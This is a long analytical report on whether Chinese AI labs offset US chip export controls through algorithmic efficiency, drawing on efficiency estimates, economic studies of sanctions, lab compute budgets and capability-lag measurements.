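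Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers more than small ones. This conclusion applies more strongly to university groups than to today's Chinese labs. DeepSeek and OpenAI both already use Transformers and know the Chinchilla result, so neither can gain on the other by adopting them. New methods could still favor the lab with more compute if they saved it proportionally more, but most of the post-2017 components that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not.

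Mixture of experts may be an exception. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold efficiency gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the design behind most of DeepSeek's savings would help a richer lab even more. Reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. However, nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

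Some efficiency gains may shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training text helped at low compute but became unnecessary with enough compute. Such a method helps a lab with little compute more than one with plenty. In *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*, a review of the field, Dwyer (2026) writes that researchers have barely tested whether rules derived on large clusters hold under tight budgets.

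### Better text or better models

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, so their experiments leave out gains from better data, which may be the largest source of efficiency gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of what is measured as algorithmic progress comes from better data. He sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. His examples include DeepSeek's latent attention and Muon, the optimiser that Moonshot adapted for Kimi K2.

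In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on different public collections of training text from the same period. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, newer text gave a gain of 12.0 and newer designs gave a gain of 3.7.

Those two figures multiply to 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total.

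Their experiment has the same weakness as Gundlach's, because the models were small. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less in large models, which have room for lower-quality material. They also think that better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss most of that benefit, and a lab that couldn't afford very large runs would not get it.

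### How fast efficiency improves

The oldest estimate comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, or about 1.7 per year.

The usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that language models become 3 times as compute-efficient each year. This is equivalent to the compute needed halving every eight months, the figure RAND cited against the Brookings argument. The study starts from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training text, and assumes that better methods make both more effective by a constant percentage each year.

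*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, so the paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as chess ratings can cover both players and puzzles. Its main method gives an estimated sixfold efficiency gain per year.

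The highest estimates measure how quickly followers catch up. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach a given capability score fell between 2023 and 2025. Across a series of scores, the median decline was 16-fold per year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57-fold. The estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and several were based on only two or three models that had set a new minimum.

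| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 6 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

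Much of the spread arises because the studies count different things. The lower estimates cover only pretraining. Scher's also includes post-training and distillation, which lets a follower reuse what a larger model has learned without counting that model's compute. Newer models may also score higher partly because they were trained with the benchmarks in mind. Scher himself expects catch-up efficiency to improve about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

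The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models with LSTMs and find that efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year. When they compare the same models with ordinary Transformers, they find no growth.

The statistical uncertainty is just as large, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 around the estimate of 3. Epoch AI's Ho, who led that study, now guesses 10 times a year once post-training is included, with a range of 2 to 50. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's serious criticism that the study falsely assumed every lab's methods were equally good at any given date, which could make the estimated growth much too fast or too slow. Because of that assumption, the 3-times figure also can't be used to tell whether constrained labs are more efficient than rich ones.

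Scher's method allows for differences between labs, and DeepSeek does well on it. Its V3.2-Exp model, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, set the record for the least compute at the highest capability level he examined. But only two models with usable compute estimates had reached that level. Most closed models were excluded because their developers don't disclose how much compute they use.

The faster estimates raise the baseline for judging DeepSeek. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the implied saving between GPT-4 and V3 is roughly sixfold. Over the same period, a gain of 6 times a year compounds to a 23-fold saving, and a gain of 16 times a year to a 128-fold saving. V3 was following GPT-4, so the natural comparison is the catch-up rate, which is the highest of the three. A follower could use several times less compute than the leader and still do no better than other followers.

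## Studies of export controls and supply shocks

Economists have studied companies that, unlike the researchers in those experiments, had to cope with a sudden loss of supplies. Most were Chinese manufacturers under US export controls, though the oldest case is the British cotton industry of the 1860s.

R&D spending at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, grew more slowly after US sanctions than before them, although a simple before-and-after comparison could suggest that sanctions encouraged research. In 2019 the US government added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12 per cent a year. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) gives figures going back to 2015, when Huawei spent 59.6 billion,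 so its spending had grown by about 19 per cent a year before the listing.

Nobody can observe what Huawei would have spent without the sanctions. Researchers estimate such figures using difference-in-differences, which compares changes at affected companies with changes at companies the policy did not affect. Suppose sanctioned companies filed 100 patents before a policy and 130 after it, while similar unaffected companies went from 100 to 145. The estimated effect is a loss of 15 patents, because filings rose by 30 in the sanctioned group and 45 in the other. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, and often match each affected company with a similar unaffected one. The method also cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, which is a problem when a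 policy affects a whole industry.

### Cotton in the American Civil War

The American Civil War reduced Britain's supply of cotton from the South, and British mills had to switch to lower-quality Indian cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used the episode to test whether a shortage changes the direction of invention. He compared British patents for the machines that mattered most for Indian cotton with patents for other spinning technology. These were gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds, and the machines that clean, loosen and straighten the fibres before spinning.

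Patents for these machines rose sharply. Inventors produced simple improvements in the first year of the war and more advanced machines later. Their activity peaked three years into the war and stayed high for a year or two after it ended. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton rebounded, even though Indian cotton had become relatively more plentiful, because the new machines made it more useful.

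This is good evidence that a supply shock can redirect invention. When American cotton became scarce, inventors worked on the substitute that mills could still buy, an example of the market-size effect in Acemoglu's theory. Hicks would have expected them to find ways of using less of the scarce input, which is the response people usually have in mind when they talk about AI.

The nearest equivalent in AI is software that gets more performance out of a weaker chip, such as the H800 or Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism is a good example, while mixture of experts is a weaker one because it reduces the arithmetic on any chip.

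Adapting to Indian cotton was also expensive. Hanlon (2013), an earlier draft of the study, quotes an account in which the investment "amounted almost to the creation of a new industry". Because the study compares some machines with others, it can't show that the shortage increased British invention overall.

### The 2007 rule on exports to China

In 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security drafted a rule restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After public comments it dropped 18 categories, and in June 2007 it restricted the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had been importing goods in any of the 59 restricted categories with those that had imported goods in some of the 18 dropped categories but none of the 59.

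The rule reduced the affected companies' imports of restricted products from the United States by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the same products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss.

The affected companies then did more research. Over the years to 2013, their R&D spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the comparison group, while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent. Applications related to the restricted products rose by 65.1 per cent and applications on other topics by 41.6 per cent. The companies were therefore doing much more than replacing the parts they had lost. (The total can't really have grown more slowly than both of its components. The likely cause is that Liu and colleagues estimated each figure separately on a transformed scale, so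 small differences between the percentages mean little.)

Chinese suppliers of the restricted products responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to those products rose by 361 per cent, but their other applications did not rise significantly. The percentage is large because the starting point was low. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies that 100 suppliers went from about two related applications a year to about nine.

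Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule. This could exaggerate the effect, because a company that developed a substitute during those years and won customers with it would appear as a supplier, while one that tried and failed might not.

The results for the importing companies have weaknesses too. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant but the increase in R&D spending did not. A third method, which excluded many companies because it required complete data for every year, gave estimates of similar size, but the increase in total patents was no longer significant.

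The bureau also didn't choose the 18 dropped products at random. It considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. China's government had its own reasons to support companies working with militarily important products, and subsidies for them would look like an effect of the US rule. Private companies accounted for most of the measured response, which makes direct state orders a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out subsidies.

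### Companies on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted particular products, the Entity List restricts particular companies, usually for every product subject to US export rules. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patenting histories. Listed companies filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than expected from this comparison. The fall was 14.0 per cent when Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, a common measure of quality.

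The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After they were listed, these companies also collaborated less with Americans. Listed companies without American collaborators showed no decline, and some estimates suggest they patented more. Losing contact with American researchers therefore seems to explain the decline better than losing American products does.

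Hayakawa and Yang studied R&D spending instead of patents at companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They matched companies on the US Entity List with companies not on it, using characteristics such as labour productivity and government subsidies. In the first year on the list, companies' R&D spending did not change significantly. Their government subsidies rose by about 23 per cent and their assets fell by about 6 per cent, although the fall in assets disappeared under a different version of the method.

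Hayakawa and Yang use the fall in assets to explain why several earlier studies found that the list encouraged research. Those studies often measured R&D spending as a share of a company's assets. If a company with 100 yuan of assets spends 5 yuan on R&D, and its assets then fall to 94 yuan, the share rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent even though the company spends no more on research. Some of the earlier studies also reported more patents, which this argument does not explain.

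*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) is a study from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It uses accounts from 2012 to 2024 for 149 Chinese companies on the list, both private and publicly traded. The researchers estimate that being put on the list reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. The estimated loss of revenue grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five.

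The study found no significant effect on solvency, a company's ability to meet its debts. But it included only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any that went bankrupt soon after being listed. The sample also covered only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list.

| Study | Affected companies | Comparison companies | Effect on innovation | Effect on sales or revenue |
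|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 restricted products | Importers of 18 dropped products | R&D up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% | Down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Joined the Entity List 2013–2019 | Similar patent history, same sector | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality | Not studied |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-market companies on the Entity List | Similar stock-market companies | No significant change in R&D | No significant change |
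| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List | Companies not yet on the list, or never on it | Not studied directly | Down 58% |

### Why the signs differ

The size of the financial loss is probably the most important difference. Under the 2007 rule, companies lost access to certain products but kept nearly all their sales, so they could pay for more research. A company that loses half its revenue has much less to spend. Albertson and colleagues suggest that customers may also see a listing as a sign of risk and buy elsewhere. However, Hayakawa and Yang found no significant fall in income, so the size of the loss is disputed. They looked mainly at the first year and at large public companies, some of which received extra subsidies.

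Cao and colleagues found smaller losses in sectors where Chinese technology was already close to American technology, and among companies that already held many patents. A company can respond to a ban with research only if it has some chance of making the missing product or doing without it.

The studies also cover different periods. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and almost 1.6 million in 2022. Difference-in-differences removes the part of this boom that the treated and control groups shared, but not the effect of a subsidy or policy change that favoured one of them.

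A patent count can change without any change in the amount of invention. Liu and colleagues counted utility models, a lesser kind of patent, along with ordinary patents, while Cao and colleagues excluded utility models. Liu and colleagues did find a similar increase among ordinary patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. A company that loses its foreign customers also has less reason to file patents abroad, even if its engineers invent as much as before.

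Cao and colleagues may even have underestimated the harm. They found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields as the sanctioned ones also patented less. If the comparison companies were also harmed, the gap between the two groups would be smaller than the true effect.

The two patent studies agree that invention increased among those who supplied what the sanctioned companies needed. Liu and colleagues found this increase among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in the technical fields that sanctioned fields draw on, and fell in the fields that draw on the sanctioned ones.

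The evidence on companies that use a scarce input is less consistent. The importers in Liu's study innovated more, and Liu and colleagues cite research by Alfaro and others finding that China's 2010 cuts to rare earth exports prompted innovation in industries outside China that depended on those metals. But in Cao's study, there was less patenting in fields that relied on sanctioned technology. AI labs use chips, so this is the evidence that applies to them.

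### Language models after US policy announcements

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues come closest to studying AI development itself in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code in collections called repositories. Developers who want to use or change someone else's repository often make their own copy, called a fork.

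Jin and colleagues counted repository forks in the five weeks before and after each of four US policy events: the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chip production. After the events, weekly forks of language-model repositories rose by an average of 0.143 per repository among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. The gap was widest around the events that directly restricted chips. They also compared language-model repositories with others to allow for general changes in activity.

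The main problem is how they decided where developers were. They counted a fork as Chinese if it happened in hours 0 to 17 of the day and as American otherwise, so 18 of the 24 hours count as Chinese. GitHub's public records use universal time, so a developer in London would count as Chinese until about six in the evening in winter, and one in New York would count as Chinese all morning. A surge of interest in Europe or India would also appear mostly in the Chinese figures.

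Other events overlapped with the controls. DeepSeek released V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 announcement, and a popular new model attracts forks regardless of US policy. Chinese policy had also encouraged open-source software since before the first chip controls. Jin and colleagues write only that the US measures were "associated with" the changes. Forks are a sign that people want to use open software, so even if the measures did cause more of them, that wouldn't be evidence that anyone had found a way to save compute.

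Their evidence on research topics is more relevant to efficiency. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms related to saving resources, including model compression, faster inference, lower memory use and cheaper training. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese contributions on these topics grew in number relative to American ones.

This apparent redirection could reflect overall growth in research, because the measure tracks the difference between two counts rather than the share of each country's research. Suppose Chinese researchers produce 100 contributions on efficiency and Americans produce 80. If both countries then double all their AI research, the gap grows from 20 to 40 even though neither has changed its priorities. Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese AI research grew sharply relative to American research, so growth without redirection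 is a serious possibility. They also count each author separately, so a paper with ten Chinese authors adds ten to the Chinese total.

Many of the search terms cover methods for adapting finished models or running them on small devices such as phones. University researchers work on these methods because they have few chips, and app developers work on them because their customers' devices have little computing power. A rise in such papers would therefore not show that Chinese labs had changed how they train frontier models. A better test would compare, before and after the controls, the share of each country's papers that are about reducing the compute used in training.

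### How much applies to frontier training

Chip controls resemble the 2007 rule more than the Entity List because they restrict a product and leave a lab free to sell its services, publish papers and read American research. The loss of American co-inventors, which explains Cao's negative result, would also do less harm to a lab that builds on public papers. The increase in research that Liu and colleagues found is therefore a more relevant precedent than Cao's result.

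But a manufacturer that can't import a component for its products can usually continue its research while it looks for an alternative, whereas a chip shortage also limits an AI lab's experiments. Liu's 49.1 per cent therefore can't serve as an estimate of how much extra research chip controls cause at DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the controls could even reduce research there.

The supplier results are easier to apply to AI, because they concern the companies that make the missing product. For AI, those are Huawei and the Chinese makers of chips and memory. If they respond as Liu's suppliers did, China will eventually have more compute. That would weaken the controls, but it wouldn't mean that Chinese labs had learned to train models with less compute.

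These studies also don't show whether constrained companies became better inventors than their American rivals. A 41.3 per cent rise in patents is relative to other Chinese companies, and a company with that rise may still be far behind American ones. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the extra research led to lasting technological improvement or substantial gains in productivity.

Repeating their method for frontier AI would be difficult. Their study covered more than 10,000 importing companies, while China has perhaps a dozen frontier labs. The controls also restricted chip sales to all of these labs at once, so there is no unaffected Chinese group to compare them with, and American labs started from too different a position to be a good comparison.

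A policy that affects some Chinese labs more than others would allow a better comparison. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to computing may be such a policy, because it should affect labs that rent chips abroad more than labs that own their chips. Researchers could compare how much training compute each group needs to reach a given level of performance before and after the rule. The labs would first need to disclose where they trained their models and on how many chips.

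## Compute budgets and the capability lag

Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed how much they spend on compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but not which chips the money buys. Test scores show how far such labs are behind the frontier. If the compensation claim is right and better methods make up for missing chips, these labs should be closer to the frontier than would be expected from their budgets.

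### What the labs spend

OpenAI's estimated R&D compute spending in 2024 was 23 times what Z.ai reported for a year and 35 times what MiniMax reported. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two Chinese companies combined.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of each budget went to the final training runs of released models. They converted each model's training FLOP into dollars by assuming a range of chip speeds and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The last two rows below follow from their percentages.

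| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $27 million | $32 million |
| All other R&D compute | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |

A lab that could copy a proven recipe exactly would spend nearly all its R&D compute on final runs. The two followers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent far smaller shares of theirs that way. For every dollar that went to final runs, Z.ai spent $7.10 on other R&D compute and MiniMax spent $3.40, compared with $9.40 at OpenAI.

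MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip much of the exploration, but it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, a slight underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the video research from the total. They call the evidence inconclusive.

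The dollar amounts are more informative than the percentages. Z.ai spent a twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on everything except final training runs and built models some months behind the frontier, so following was far cheaper than exploring. Z.ai may still have wanted to run many experiments that it couldn't afford.

These ratios compare spending, not computing power. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, and Z.ai's figure mainly covers fees to outside computing providers, not hardware it owns. The Chinese figures also cover later months than OpenAI's. Because everyone's spending was rising, this makes the gap look smaller than it was.

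The compute gap is narrower for single training runs than for total budgets. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative, and the open-weight models Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴. On these estimates, GPT-5 took 11 to 16 times as much compute as the open-weight models. Tenfold is a fair round number for the gap between training runs, but too small for the total budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax.

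### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It rates models and benchmarks together, using the same method Ho and colleagues used to measure efficiency. GPT-5 scores 150. To find the capability lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes that day's best open-weight model and counts back to the last date when the best closed model was no better.

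Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. By these scores, K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. The lag grows until a better open-weight model appears.

Scores contain errors, so Epoch AI also recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Its lenient rule treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those samples. If K2.6 met this rule against Gemini 3 Pro and the GPT-5.2 models of December, its lag at release would shrink to about two and a half months, because the next record came on 5 February.

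Measuring a follower's lag by matching its score to a frontier model's is difficult because the frontier moves in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Matching it to the earlier model overstates the lag, and matching it to the later one understates it. Comparing smooth trend lines avoids this choice but can hide a sudden change.

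### The general lag, 2023 to May 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months for the year so far. These figures don't show that the lag grew, because the first averages over levels of capability and the second over days, and the half-month difference is well inside the margin of error.

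The four-month estimate depends on the lenient rule. If Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap in points gives a similar estimate of nearly seven months, because open-weight models were 8 points behind and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The lag has also disappeared once, from July to September 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Anthropic 2.7 × 10²⁵. The open developer caught up by using more compute than its closed rival, so this case does not support the claim that scarce compute drives innovation.

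Comparing models by country separates labs with scarce compute from labs with ample compute better than comparing open models with closed ones does, because some open models, such as Llama, are American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and always by at least four.

### Readings from the summer and autumn of 2026

By late November 2026 Epoch AI had not published a newer figure for general capability. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, includes two narrower results from the autumn. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. Barry used Epoch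 AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a slightly shorter lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its tests on two kinds of problem. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

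The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI gives this test less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

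AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The comparison doesn't include the large jump that closed models made in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

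These two findings are compatible because the lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's score, not how much they have improved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same point using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old, while the best closed model scored 60.

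Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It used data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a human expert. Mozilla also calculated that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. None of the other autumn estimates suggests anything like that, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

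In the latest reading, from 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot.

Open models now appear further behind than a 93-day lag would suggest. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In Mozilla's data, which ended on 1 September, the best open model was only three points behind.

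Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, adding tests on which Chinese models do somewhat worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The older Kimi K3 had scored 57 on July's version, so its successor's 47 must be on a different scale. New American models also account for some of the wider gap, but the published totals don't show how much.

Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure is Barry's result, which covers only cybersecurity.

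### The lag in effective compute

A lag in months can be converted roughly into a gap in compute. Suppose that compute at the frontier grows fivefold each year and that methods become three times as efficient, the usual estimate for language models. Effective compute, *A* × *C*, then grows 15-fold a year. Four months is a third of a year, and the cube root of 15 is about 2.5, so the leader has about 2.5 times as much effective compute as a lab four months behind.

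If that lab has a tenth of the leader's actual compute, it must get about four times as much out of each FLOP (10 ÷ 2.5). If its methods were only as good as the leader's, it would be about ten months behind.

| Lag in months | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Factor left to explain if the compute gap is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
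| 10.2 | 10 | 1 |

Better methods could supply the missing factor, but only if the leader doesn't have them. Copying the leader's methods would only make the two values of *A* equal. Training on a rival's outputs can help more than copying methods, because it passes on some of what the rival's compute produced. The lab may also have chips that outsiders haven't counted.

Following other labs also helps if the tenfold gap is in R&D compute, because a lab that explores less can put more of its budget into the final training run. MiniMax's share for final runs is 2.4 times OpenAI's, which would cover more than half of a factor of four on a logarithmic scale. Z.ai's share is only 1.3 times OpenAI's.

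The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate from benchmark scores, the factor left over is 3.2. If it grows 1.6-fold a year, which is Patel and Han's figure, the factor left over is 5.

A more serious problem is that the four-month lag is measured using the best open-weight model on each day, whichever lab made it, while a budget belongs to one lab. Z.ai is the lab whose own lag and budget are both known. Its GLM-5 scored 146.6 on the ECI in February 2026, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed ten months earlier. In April, GLM-5.1 almost exactly matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old. After accounting for these lags, the 23-fold gap in R&D spending leaves a factor of about 2.5 for GLM-5 and 3.8 for GLM-5.1. This check is rough because the spending period ended about seven months before GLM-5 came out, but it doesn't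 suggest that the factor is much above four.

The calculation also assumes that one value of *A* describes all the leaders. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, almost eight times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. If two labs with plenty of chips can differ this much, scarcity isn't needed to explain a factor of four at a constrained lab.

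Two other simplifications have opposite effects. Experiments on the Transformer suggest that some methods save proportionally more compute in large runs. If so, a lab with a tenth of the compute has less than a tenth of the effective compute, which leaves more to explain. But a model can also score higher by writing more tokens before it answers. Kimi K3 used far more tokens per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of its score came from compute used after training.

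### Unreleased models and practised benchmarks

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag is probably too low. It can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and the leading closed labs don't always release their best models, for safety or commercial reasons. For example, its table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind with no ECI score.

Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI thinks their developers may work harder at raising public scores. A lab can do this without cheating. If it keeps adjusting its training until its model scores higher on a well-known coding test, the score will overstate how well the model codes.

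Both errors make constrained labs look more efficient than they are. If closed labs typically wait two months longer than open labs to release a finished model, a measured lag of four months is really six, and the factor left to explain drops from 4.1 to 2.6.

Results outside the usual public benchmarks suggest the error is modest. The lag was four to seven months on AISI's tasks and seven on the furniture test, compared with four to six on the ECI. AISI also thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The furniture result may have more to do with weak image processing than with practice on public benchmarks.

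*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that every benchmark is a product of its era, so it is a mistake to judge all past models by one fixed set. Once the leading models get nearly full marks on a test, followers can close the gap on it even while falling behind at newer kinds of work. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by revising its index, but scores from different versions can't be compared.

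### Compensation or cheap following

A steady lag is weaker evidence than it seems that constrained labs make up for scarce compute through innovation. If they always have a tenth of the leaders' compute and everyone's methods improve at the same rate, the lag will stay the same. In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI suggests that the capability gap has changed little because the overall compute gap has changed little.

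The lag is shorter than ten months, which needs explaining. The best evidence that constrained labs have better methods would be a higher score from the same training compute. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models within two weeks of each other, both trained with just under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the ECI and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, a five-point difference equal to about four months of progress at the frontier.

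But the margins of error on those scores overlap, and Alibaba may have tuned its model more closely to public benchmarks. OpenAI also had an obvious reason to keep its best methods out of a model that rivals could download and study, so gpt-oss-120b probably contains only the methods it was willing to share.

Cheap following explains other facts better. Every model that has set a record on the ECI since 2023 came from the United States. A lab that works by following can get very close to the frontier but can't pass it, while a lab with much better methods of its own should sometimes take the lead, at least briefly. (It might also fail to, if its methods were four times as good and its compute ten times smaller.)

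But the lag is almost too short for simple copying. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that knew how to reproduce a rival's new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own. A four-month lag would leave about one month to work out what the rival did. Either the followers were already working on the same ideas, or they could add the new ability to an existing model without a full training run, as DeepSeek and OpenAI's other imitators could with reasoning.

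Followers with plenty of chips offer a way to separate the effect of following from the effect of scarcity, but there are few of them and their results are mixed. When Meta released the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026, its ECI score was about two months behind the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the same measure that month. That fits the view that chips shorten the lag, but Amazon's Ergo is evidence against it, since it was almost three months further behind than Kimi K2.6.

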